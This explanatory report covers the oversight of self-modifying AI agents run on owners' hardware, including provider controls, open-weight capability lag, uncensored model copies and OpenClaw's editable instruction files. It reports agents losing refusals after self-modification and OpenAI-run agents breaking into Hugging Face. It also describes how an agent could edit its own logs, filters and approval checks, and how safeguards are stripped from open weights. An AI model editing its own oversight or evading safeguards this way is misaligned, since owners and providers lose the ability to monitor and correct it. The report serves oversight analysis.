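# Oversight of self-modifying AI agents that run on their owners' hardware

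## What self-modifying agents are and what a hosting provider can do about them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, inside software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Some agents are self-modifying, which means they can rewrite their own starting instructions, notes, tools, loop code and, more rarely, the model's trained parameters, or weights. When the model runs on a company's servers, the company receives each request and can stop answering. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, then run and alter them without the company's involvement. When such a model drives a self-modifying agent on a home computer or an office server, oversight depends on the owner (the person or organisation that controls the machine and started the agent) and on what outsiders can detect or require.

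### The parts of an agent

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the field, represents an agent at time t as a pair, A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t). θ is the model's weights, and Σ is the scaffold (some writers say "harness"), which is everything else: prompts, memory, tools and control code. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold provides continuity by storing what happened and sending it back to the model.

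Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its scaffold is public and runs on the user's computer, while its model normally runs on OpenAI's servers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one turn of the agent's work. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The scaffold assembles a request from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, at the end, the user's message. OpenAI's server passes this request to the model, which returns a shell command to print the README. The scaffold runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the end of the request and sends it all again. A turn can include hundreds of commands. It ends when the model returns an ordinary message, such as one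 saying that the diagram has been added.

That turn changed the README and lengthened the conversation, but it didn't change the agent. Ren and colleagues treat a growing conversation as passing state, which the scaffold typically discards when the task ends. Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own scaffold or weights and that affects its later behaviour. It can differ little from an ordinary file edit. For example, Codex can take its general instructions from a file that the user names in a settings file in the home folder. An agent with permission to write to that file could change the instructions for every later session, using the same shell tool with which it read the README.

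### What an agent can change about itself

An owner who wants to keep track of such changes has an easier time with some parts than with others.

| What changes | How visible it is | How to undo it | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Plain text; comparing two versions shows every edit | Restore the old file | Every session that loads the file |
| Memory | Readable, but the weight of an entry in later decisions is unclear | Delete entries or restore a dated copy | Tasks for which the scaffold retrieves the entry |
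| Tools | Readable code; a flaw can lie dormant until a particular input | Remove the tool | Every task that uses the tool |
| Control code | Readable code; its effect on behaviour is hard to predict | Restore the old version | Every task, including any logging and permission checks |
| Weights | Comparing files shows that numbers changed, and nothing about what they do | Reload a saved copy | Everything the model does |

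OpenClaw, an agent that can edit its own instructions, belongs in the top row of the table. Agents in the bottom row are rarer, though one retrained its own model during maintenance work. Undoing a change restores only the agent and does not recall messages it sent in the meantime.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tries to generalize such comparisons into a scheme of five layers: pretraining, post-training alignment (the training that sets a model's defaults and refusals), self-description, memory, and changes to the weights while the agent is in use. Developers set the first two before the agent starts, so the agent can alter only the last three. The scheme has no layer for tools or control code, which is a strange gap because control code usually contains an agent's logging and permission checks.

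Tallam scores each layer between 0 and 1 on how often it changes (μ), how strongly it influences behaviour (c), how reversible it is (r) and how observable it is (o). A "governance load" then follows:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + ε)

The small constant ε, here 0.05, keeps the result finite when a layer is almost invisible. Self-description changes constantly (μ = 1.00) but is fully visible and easy to restore, so it scores only 0.02. Memory scores 0.61 and weights score 0.90. Tallam argues from these results that observability falls as consequences grow. But the inputs are illustrative guesses, as Tallam acknowledges, and the results can't support the claim because the guesses already assume that observability falls as influence rises.

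The paper includes an experiment that tested whether restoring an agent's old self-description also restores its old behaviour. The agent ran on a hosted model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, and a second OpenAI model acted as judge. Tallam replaced a self-description that called for care and caution with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new text, and then put the old text back. The agent answered five workplace questions, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. On a seven-point scale of how far answers showed the decisive style, the original agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories 7.0, and the restored agent 5.4. The restored agent therefore kept 68% of the shift, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

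That figure is easy to overinterpret. The memories came from a simulated user who kept asking for speed and few caveats, so an agent that goes on giving that user quick answers is partly doing what the user wanted. Tallam also didn't test an agent that collected the same memories under the original self-description, so we can't tell whether the edit mattered at all. A follow-up pilot used two hosted models from different companies, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a fixed set of 50 neutral technical questions and answers as the memory. Behaviour again failed to return to baseline, but Tallam concedes that the pilot cannot distinguish a lasting effect of the earlier edit from the effect of giving the model any extra text.

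Tallam also notes that restoring the self-description and clearing the memory together returns such an agent to baseline by construction, because the model then receives the same input as at the start. This is probably the paper's most useful point for an owner. An owner who has a dated copy of everything can quite easily undo changes to memory, which is hard to do by restoring the instructions alone. It is harder to know that something went wrong and which date to go back to.

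*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how the visibility of a change relates to its consequences. It measured how safely agents behaved before and after they changed themselves. One agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B and distilled strategies from its past coding work into a text memory. Before doing so, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code in a standard test. With three rounds of memories in its context, it refused 54.4%. In another experiment, a program optimised the workflow of an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, again for coding performance, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and picked one of them. This looked harmless, but the selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was harmful.

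Both changes were in readable text or code. Agents did no better with tools they had built themselves. Across eight models and 25 test cases, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Retraining also made agents less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, and a short round of extra safety training afterwards repaired only part of the damage. Safety declined gradually during retraining, whereas a customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for dozens of rounds and then collapsed around round 60, after a customer gave it a high rating for an unjustified refund.

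Whether Tallam's claim holds therefore depends on what "visible" means. If it means that a person can open the file and read the change, the claim is wrong, because some of the largest measured effects came from files anyone could read. If it means that a reader could tell from the change what the agent will now do, the claim seems right for weights, but it also applies to memory and control code, which are well above the bottom layer. An owner who reviewed every edit but never tested the edited agent would have missed the harmless-looking workflow. The experiments used different models and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the layers.

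### What a provider can do

How much anyone besides the owner can notice about an agent depends on where its model and scaffold run. In a hosted deployment, a provider runs the model, and often the scaffold too, and can log, filter or cut off use of the model. In a hybrid deployment, the provider runs the model but the scaffold runs on the owner's machine, as is normally the case with Codex CLI. In a fully local deployment, both run on hardware the owner controls.

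In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list what a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. They point out that the host loses all of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. Hybrid deployment gives the host an intermediate level of control.

| Power | Provider runs model and scaffold | Hybrid | Fully local |
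|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Requests and the agent's own files | Requests, including any file contents the scaffold sends | None, unless the owner keeps logs |
| Filter | What goes into and out of the model, and the agent's actions | What goes into and out of the model | Only a filter that the owner leaves running |
| Refuse | Any request | Any request to the model | Only refusals trained into the weights |
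| Suspend | The whole agent | The model; the owner can connect another | None |
| Investigate | From the provider's records | From stored requests | Only with access to the owner's machine |
| Patch | Everything, for all users at once | The model at once; the scaffold when the owner updates it | When the owner chooses to install a new version |

In the hybrid case, the provider can learn a good deal about self-modification but can't prevent it. If an agent rewrites its instructions, the provider receives the new text with the next request that uses them, and can spot the edit by comparing the text with older logs. A change to the control code stays on the owner's machine, so the provider sees only its effects on later requests. The agent can't change the model's weights unless the provider sells a retraining service, in which case the provider can monitor the retraining.

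A provider also does not always keep the data it receives. Bolin describes customers with "zero data retention", for whom OpenAI stores a decryption key but not the data, so an investigator who arrived a month later would presumably find little. Where records exist, they can be detailed. The evaluation organisation METR could reconstruct how agents that OpenAI was running came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face in summer 2026, because OpenAI held transcripts of their reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, and *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Sabin, 2026) puts the material at 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

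A hybrid agent is easy to make fully local. According to *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026), a single option redirects Codex CLI's requests from OpenAI's servers to a model on the same machine. The scaffold works as before, including any instructions and memories the agent has written for itself, though the local model may be weaker. A provider that suspends an account therefore cuts off access to its own model, but the agent may well continue with a local one.

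Developers can't roll back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, as they can with a model they host. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

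Whether any of this makes open-weight models more likely to escape human control is less settled. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, leaves loss of control out of its list of risks on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. It openly discusses other risks, including that developers cannot observe how people use a model after release. But that is also a reason to expect little evidence either way, because an agent that went wrong on a private machine would leave its traces there.

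### Three kinds of owner

When no hosting provider is involved, oversight depends almost entirely on the owner. A cooperative owner wants oversight and maintains it, an inattentive owner doesn't check what the agent is doing, and an uncooperative owner intends to avoid oversight.

When a developer ships a safety filter alongside an open-weight model, its effect depends on the owner. A cooperative owner installs it and reads its warnings. An inattentive owner gets some protection if the filter is on by default, and none if it needs setting up. An uncooperative owner deletes it, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for anyone with access to the model. A corrected version of the model has much the same limitation, since, as Tse and colleagues observe, a fix works only if people adopt it.

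Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove than a separate filter. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome. Size gives some protection for now. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes serious hardware and skill. Retraining on harmless data sometimes weakens the same safeguards, so an inattentive owner can lose them by accident.

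Even if the owner cooperates, an agent with permission to write to the folder that holds the filter, the log or the backup can edit those files.

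## The spread of capable open-weight models to personal hardware

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best public closed ones, but they are far too large for an ordinary home computer. The models that do fit on one are weaker, and it is less clear that they can keep an agent working for hours without help.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time since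 that date. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the data and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

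*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different composite score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. A closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Measuring only on release day therefore understates the average lag. Epoch avoids this problem by averaging over every day in its window.

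Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open and closed models, because developers can train for questions they can read. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from around mid-2026, used nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. It set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and measured how long after the first closed model an open model crossed each one. The gap was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The authors suspect the gap in real work is larger still, since the big closed labs learn more from paying customers.

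Some of that difference may not be real. Testers often run open models on third-party hosts to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private benchmarks. Both problems would make closed models look further ahead than they are. But Epoch also finds evidence that open models do worse on private tests, and points out that closed labs don't always release their strongest models. The lag is probably longer than four months, though nobody has established how much longer.

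Hacking tests give similar results for work that agents do over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched models released just under seven months earlier. Open models from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on hacking and one from six months earlier overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the hacking lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

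It is hard to say whether the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and finds that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first leading closed model. But that closed model no longer leads by the time an open model matches it, and three eras are little evidence of a trend. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the gap has been growing since January 2025, and Epoch's average gap rose from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on the tests they chose.

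### What fits on a machine at home

To run at a useful speed, a model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). The memory they need is easy to calculate:

bytes for weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so 30 billion parameters need about 15 GB and one trillion need about 500 GB. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). The last column of the table divides the size of the weights by the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card, and leaves out all other memory needs.

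| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 32 GB cards for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

A model also needs working memory, mostly for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI budgeted 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and 2 GiB for other software. The RTX 4090's advertised 24 GB is about 22.4 GiB, the binary unit that software uses. A model with 27 billion parameters just fits, since 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2. The RTX 5090 can hold a model with up to about 40 billion parameters.

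Agents leave less memory for weights because their conversations grow past 8,000 tokens, which is only about 6,000 words. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens would need a cache of 15 GiB. On the RTX 5090, that leaves 29.8 − 15 − 2 = 12.8 GiB for weights, or about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. There are ways to shrink the cache, so this isn't a hard limit, but a longer context still leaves less room for the model.

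A trillion-parameter model needs more expensive hardware than a small one. A server with eight data-centre GPUs of 80 GB each has 640 GB, enough for Ergo but less than half of what Kimi K3 needs. An owner can offload part of a model to ordinary computer memory, which is slow, or use an Apple computer whose processors share one pool of memory. Universities and companies can afford to run the largest models on their own hardware, but most households can't. A private person could rent a server, but then a cloud company can switch the machine off.

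Epoch estimated in August 2025 that the best models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU trail the best models of any size by "6 to 12 months". It fitted a trend line to each group, and the average distance between the lines was 6.3 months on a composite index, just over seven on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on users' votes for the better chat answer. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model from July 2025, scored 74% on graduate-level science questions, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Exam questions and chat votes are also weak evidence of whether a model can recover from its own mistakes late in a long task.

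Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports more recently that, as of September 2026, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on one GPU scored 23 points below. Because Mozilla measured the gap in points and Epoch measured it in months, comparing their results can't show whether small models have gained ground since 2025.

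The largest open models are now capable agents. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, states that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test that used the same scaffold for every model. In results collected by Mozilla, mostly from tests run by vendors, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on command-line tasks and OpenAI's Sol scored 88.8. AISI's longest published test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

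Evidence on how well models small enough for a gaming graphics card do agent work is mostly anecdotal. A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models?* had access to both Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and sometimes chose the 27B model because it automates a lot of dull work but "forces tight supervision". The programmer saw this as an advantage in a coding assistant, but it would be a risk in an agent that edits itself unattended. Demand for models of this size is still strong. 凤凰网 reports that Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, a record for the site.

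Open-weight models also often run on hosted services instead of their users' hardware. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one company that hosts such models, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. An agent that uses such a service is in a hosted or hybrid deployment, so a provider can still oversee it.

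### Copies without safety training

An owner who wants a model that doesn't refuse can usually download one that somebody else has already altered. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safety training. By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories (a repository usually holds one model), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The number of users is smaller, because people often download the same model again when they set up a new machine. For comparison, one ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the total may include some models whose safety training is intact.

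Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. Partial compliance counted as compliance, and nonsense counted as refusal. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgments of compliance matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of 300 sampled cases. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

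The contrast is too large for most objections to the method to overturn. But the selection of the 20 models favoured large and recent ones from each family, so 80% isn't an estimate for all 8,608. The test also measured willingness, and a willing model may still give a useless answer. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), removed safeguards from models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and tested their biochemical and hacking abilities. The dangerous capability this exposed grew with model size. A modified model on a gaming card can therefore do less harm than a giant one, even if it is just as compliant.

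Other counts differ because the researchers searched and sorted differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separated originals from copies and found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed versions, most of them made by people other than the original developers. This separation matters more than the totals because the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites if Hugging Face deletes an original. About 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on many laptops.

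### What a developer can do before release

Besides meeting legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, a developer can test a model, offer it as a hosted service, and change its training before releasing the weights. The hosted period can be short. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which leaves little time to find a serious problem and retrain.

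The most direct change is to filter the training data. If a developer removes texts on, say, making chemical weapons before training, the model never learns the material. Refusal training teaches the model not to share what it knows, so anyone who undoes the refusals gets the knowledge back. With a filtered model, that person must find the missing material and teach it, although an agent with web access can look some of it up. Filtering also suits narrow knowledge better than general skill. An agent modifies itself by writing code and editing files, and a developer can't filter out those abilities without ruining the model as an agent.

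A developer can also train a model to resist later fine-tuning, which is further training by whoever downloads it. The developer simulates such attempts during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. The results so far are discouraging. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) describes TamperBench, a standard set of attacks that the university built with the research group FAR.AI and others. The team tested 21 popular open-weight models and got past the safeguards of every one. This fits the view of Casper and colleagues that safeguards can at best make removal burdensome, but the count doesn't show how much work it took to get past each model's safeguards.

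Some developers release models with few safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits. It also found that the model may be better than other Chinese open models at resisting hijacking, in which text that an agent reads takes over its behaviour. Owners are more likely to keep this protection on their machines than to keep refusals, because they benefit from it.

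### The argument over open release

The case for open-weight models starts with their benefits to owners. AISI, which supports oversight, lists privacy (no data goes back to the developer), freedom to adapt a model, and a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Its own researchers need access to weights for some of their safety work. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, adds that open models help people whom the market serves badly, such as a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Open models also compete on price. 凤凰网 quotes $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, which GLM-5.2 beat in one web design test.

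The same independence worries AISI. Nobody can withdraw a model that runs on private systems, so releasing one with dangerous abilities creates what AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". On this view, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed systems perhaps 4 to 7 months to fix weaknesses before similar abilities are available without safeguards.

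Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders can move. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Epoch's October 2026 work on the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's point about speed. In that work, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Many organisations can't patch quickly enough for Delangue's argument to hold for them.

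Some objections to openness have little to do with safety. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who says a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it has a financial stake. The US government debated a ban on open models in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

Sceptics doubt that any of this matters much on personal hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models and 17% said the models weren't good enough. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, go further and argue that every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent has to pass through a small number of cloud providers. That claim is too strong now that anyone with a large enough server can run Kimi K3, but it fairly describes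 how most people use models of that size. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese report on Hugging Face data, says that models with over 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of all downloads, and those under one billion for 83%. These figures seem to support the sceptics, but they don't show how many people run agents at home, because many of the tiny models are presumably components for search or classification.

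The sceptics are probably right that few households can run a strong agent today. But if the lag that Epoch measured in 2025 still holds, an open-weight model running on a single gaming card will match the benchmark scores of today's best closed models by the end of 2027.

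## OpenClaw, an agent that can edit its own instructions

OpenClaw is a free, open-source scaffold that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends it requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it passes them to a model the owner has chosen. OpenClaw keeps the agent's instructions and memories in text files, and by default the agent can edit those files without anyone's approval.

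### Origin and stewardship

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version ran on a Mac, took messages from WhatsApp and used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. Over the next four days it collected 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 3 March it became the most-starred software project there, and by late April it had more than 360,000 stars.

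Stars measure attention better than use. In summer 2026 OpenClaw reported "4.5 million new claws" a week, but that isn't a count of users either, because one owner can start many agents and abandon most of them.

*OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported in February that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. That foundation is now a US non-profit with full-time staff. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions. He and the foundation can change the defaults in the next version, but they can't switch off installed copies. The licence also lets anyone alter the code, and Li and colleagues classify more than 50 derivatives.

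Most owners probably use a hosted model, though OpenClaw doesn't appear to have published figures. Local models also work, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw package installs OpenClaw together with open-weight models in one command. But OpenClaw's long requests are demanding for a home graphics card. Epoch AI estimates that even 20,000 tokens take up half the memory of an RTX 5090. OpenClaw's instruction files can add as many as 60,000 characters, or roughly 15,000 tokens, to a request, and in April 2026 OpenClaw put a scheduled wake-up with the full conversation history at about 100,000 tokens. Leaving out the history cuts a wake-up to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, which makes local use feasible.

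### One turn, step by step

Each OpenClaw agent has a folder, called the workspace, that holds most of what distinguishes it from the others. The table is based on the late-November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*.

| File | Contents | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and notes on local tools | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits | Every session |
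| USER.md | The owner's preferences, written as directives | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term facts and decisions | Private main session only |
| Daily logs | What happened on each day | Today's and yesterday's, by recommendation |

In May 2026, the notes on tools were still in a separate file, TOOLS.md. These notes are only guidance, so deleting a tool from them doesn't remove the agent's access to it.

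Suppose the owner asks on Telegram for a later dentist appointment. A background program, the Gateway, receives the message and assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the workspace files, descriptions of the tools, a list of installed skills and a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes this reminder as advisory, since it can influence the model but doesn't enforce anything. The Gateway adds the conversation and the new message, and sends everything to the model.

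The turn then continues as in Codex CLI, perhaps starting with a command to open the calendar. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the agent can read, write and edit files and run shell commands unless the owner restricts those tools. It can therefore finish by adding a line to USER.md saying that the owner prefers morning appointments.

In May, OpenClaw loaded the workspace files on every turn. By late November it loaded them on the first turn of a new session, so most edits probably now take full effect only in the next session. The difference is small, because an agent that has just made an edit still has it in the current conversation.

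### Scheduled wake-ups and skills

OpenClaw also wakes agents when nobody has written to them. In April 2026 it used a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, which the agent usually read every 30 minutes. The owner could ask the agent to rewrite the checklist, or give it standing permission to do so whenever the list became outdated. By late November, ordinary scheduled jobs had replaced the checklist, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. Setup creates one such job, which normally runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation. During a run, the agent can rewrite the notes attached to the job.

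The new design is slightly worse for an owner who monitors the agent's files. The notes are now in a database outside the workspace, so a backup of the workspace no longer includes them, and the owner has to know the command that prints them. A check with nothing to report also ends without a message, so an agent can wake 48 times a day, and sometimes edit its own files when it does, without its owner seeing a new message.

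A skill is a folder of written instructions for a particular kind of job, often with scripts. Owners download skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, and agents can write their own. The prompt lists only a summary and a location for each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. If two skills have the same name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace. An agent can therefore override a skill that came with OpenClaw by writing another with the same name there, without changing the original.

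### A sentence saved on Monday

Suppose the owner has meetings all Monday and writes, "I'm busy today, just answer the suppliers yourself." The agent answers three emails. It notes the meetings in Monday's log and adds a line to USER.md: "Answer supplier emails without asking first." This wording follows OpenClaw's guidance to keep only current, undated directives in USER.md and to put their history in the daily log.

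On Friday a supplier asks whether an 8% price rise is acceptable. A new session loads USER.md and the logs for Thursday and Friday. It doesn't load Monday's log, the only file that mentions the meetings. The model therefore receives a standing instruction to answer suppliers without asking the owner, with nothing to indicate that the owner meant it for a single day. It accepts the price rise. In the chat, the owner sees at most a note that the agent has answered a supplier.

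To prevent this, the owner would have had to read USER.md before Friday and realise that a line about emails also covered prices. To trace the line afterwards, the owner would need Monday's log or the transcript of Monday's conversation, which is in another database. A version history would also help. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and comparing Sunday's version with Monday's would show the added line among everything else the agent wrote that day. But OpenClaw leaves the timing of these records to the owner's instructions, and a weekly record could easily come too late. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the university research group Bau Lab, offers a dashboard of edits to an agent's files, but few owners will set up something similar.

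The provider of a hosted model would receive the new line too, but it has no particular reason to notice it.

Experiments suggest that a single saved sentence can change an agent's behavior, but not reliably. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted in an agent's memory an invented habit of adding a short "Risk and Assumption Review" to its documents. The review appeared in the results of 14 out of 30 tasks with the habit in memory, and in none without it. The agent met 43.5% of the quality criteria with the habit in memory and 46.4% without it, so an owner who judged only the quality of the work would have had little reason to look further. An explicit instruction from the user removed the habit completely, and a general rule in memory against unrequested additions reduced it to 4 tasks in 30.

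The paper's default model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model. Because the researchers wrote the sentence themselves, the experiment can't show how often agents save harmful sentences on their own. It suggests that testing an edited agent once isn't enough, because the habit was absent from more than half of the results.

### Defaults that matter for oversight

OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. Sandboxing was off by default in both May 2026 (OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*) and September (OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*). The agent also runs shell commands on the owner's machine without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional, since the agent serves one trusted owner.

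An owner who turns sandboxing on can still leave the most important session outside it. One setting sandboxes only group chats and other secondary sessions and leaves the main session running directly on the machine. MEMORY.md loads in the main session, and the default wake-up job runs there too. A sandbox also doesn't necessarily protect the agent's instructions. With read-only access to the workspace, the agent loses its editing tools, but with read-write access it can rewrite SOUL.md from inside the sandbox.

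In May 2026 the prompt also included the location of OpenClaw's source code, which was a local folder if the owner had installed OpenClaw from a copy of the code repository and a GitHub address otherwise. With a local copy, an unsandboxed agent can edit its own control code, including any logging or approval checks there. Steinberger wanted the agent to be able to modify itself. "People talk about self-modifying software, I just built it," he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. The attraction is that owners who can't program can change a feature they dislike by asking the agent to do it.

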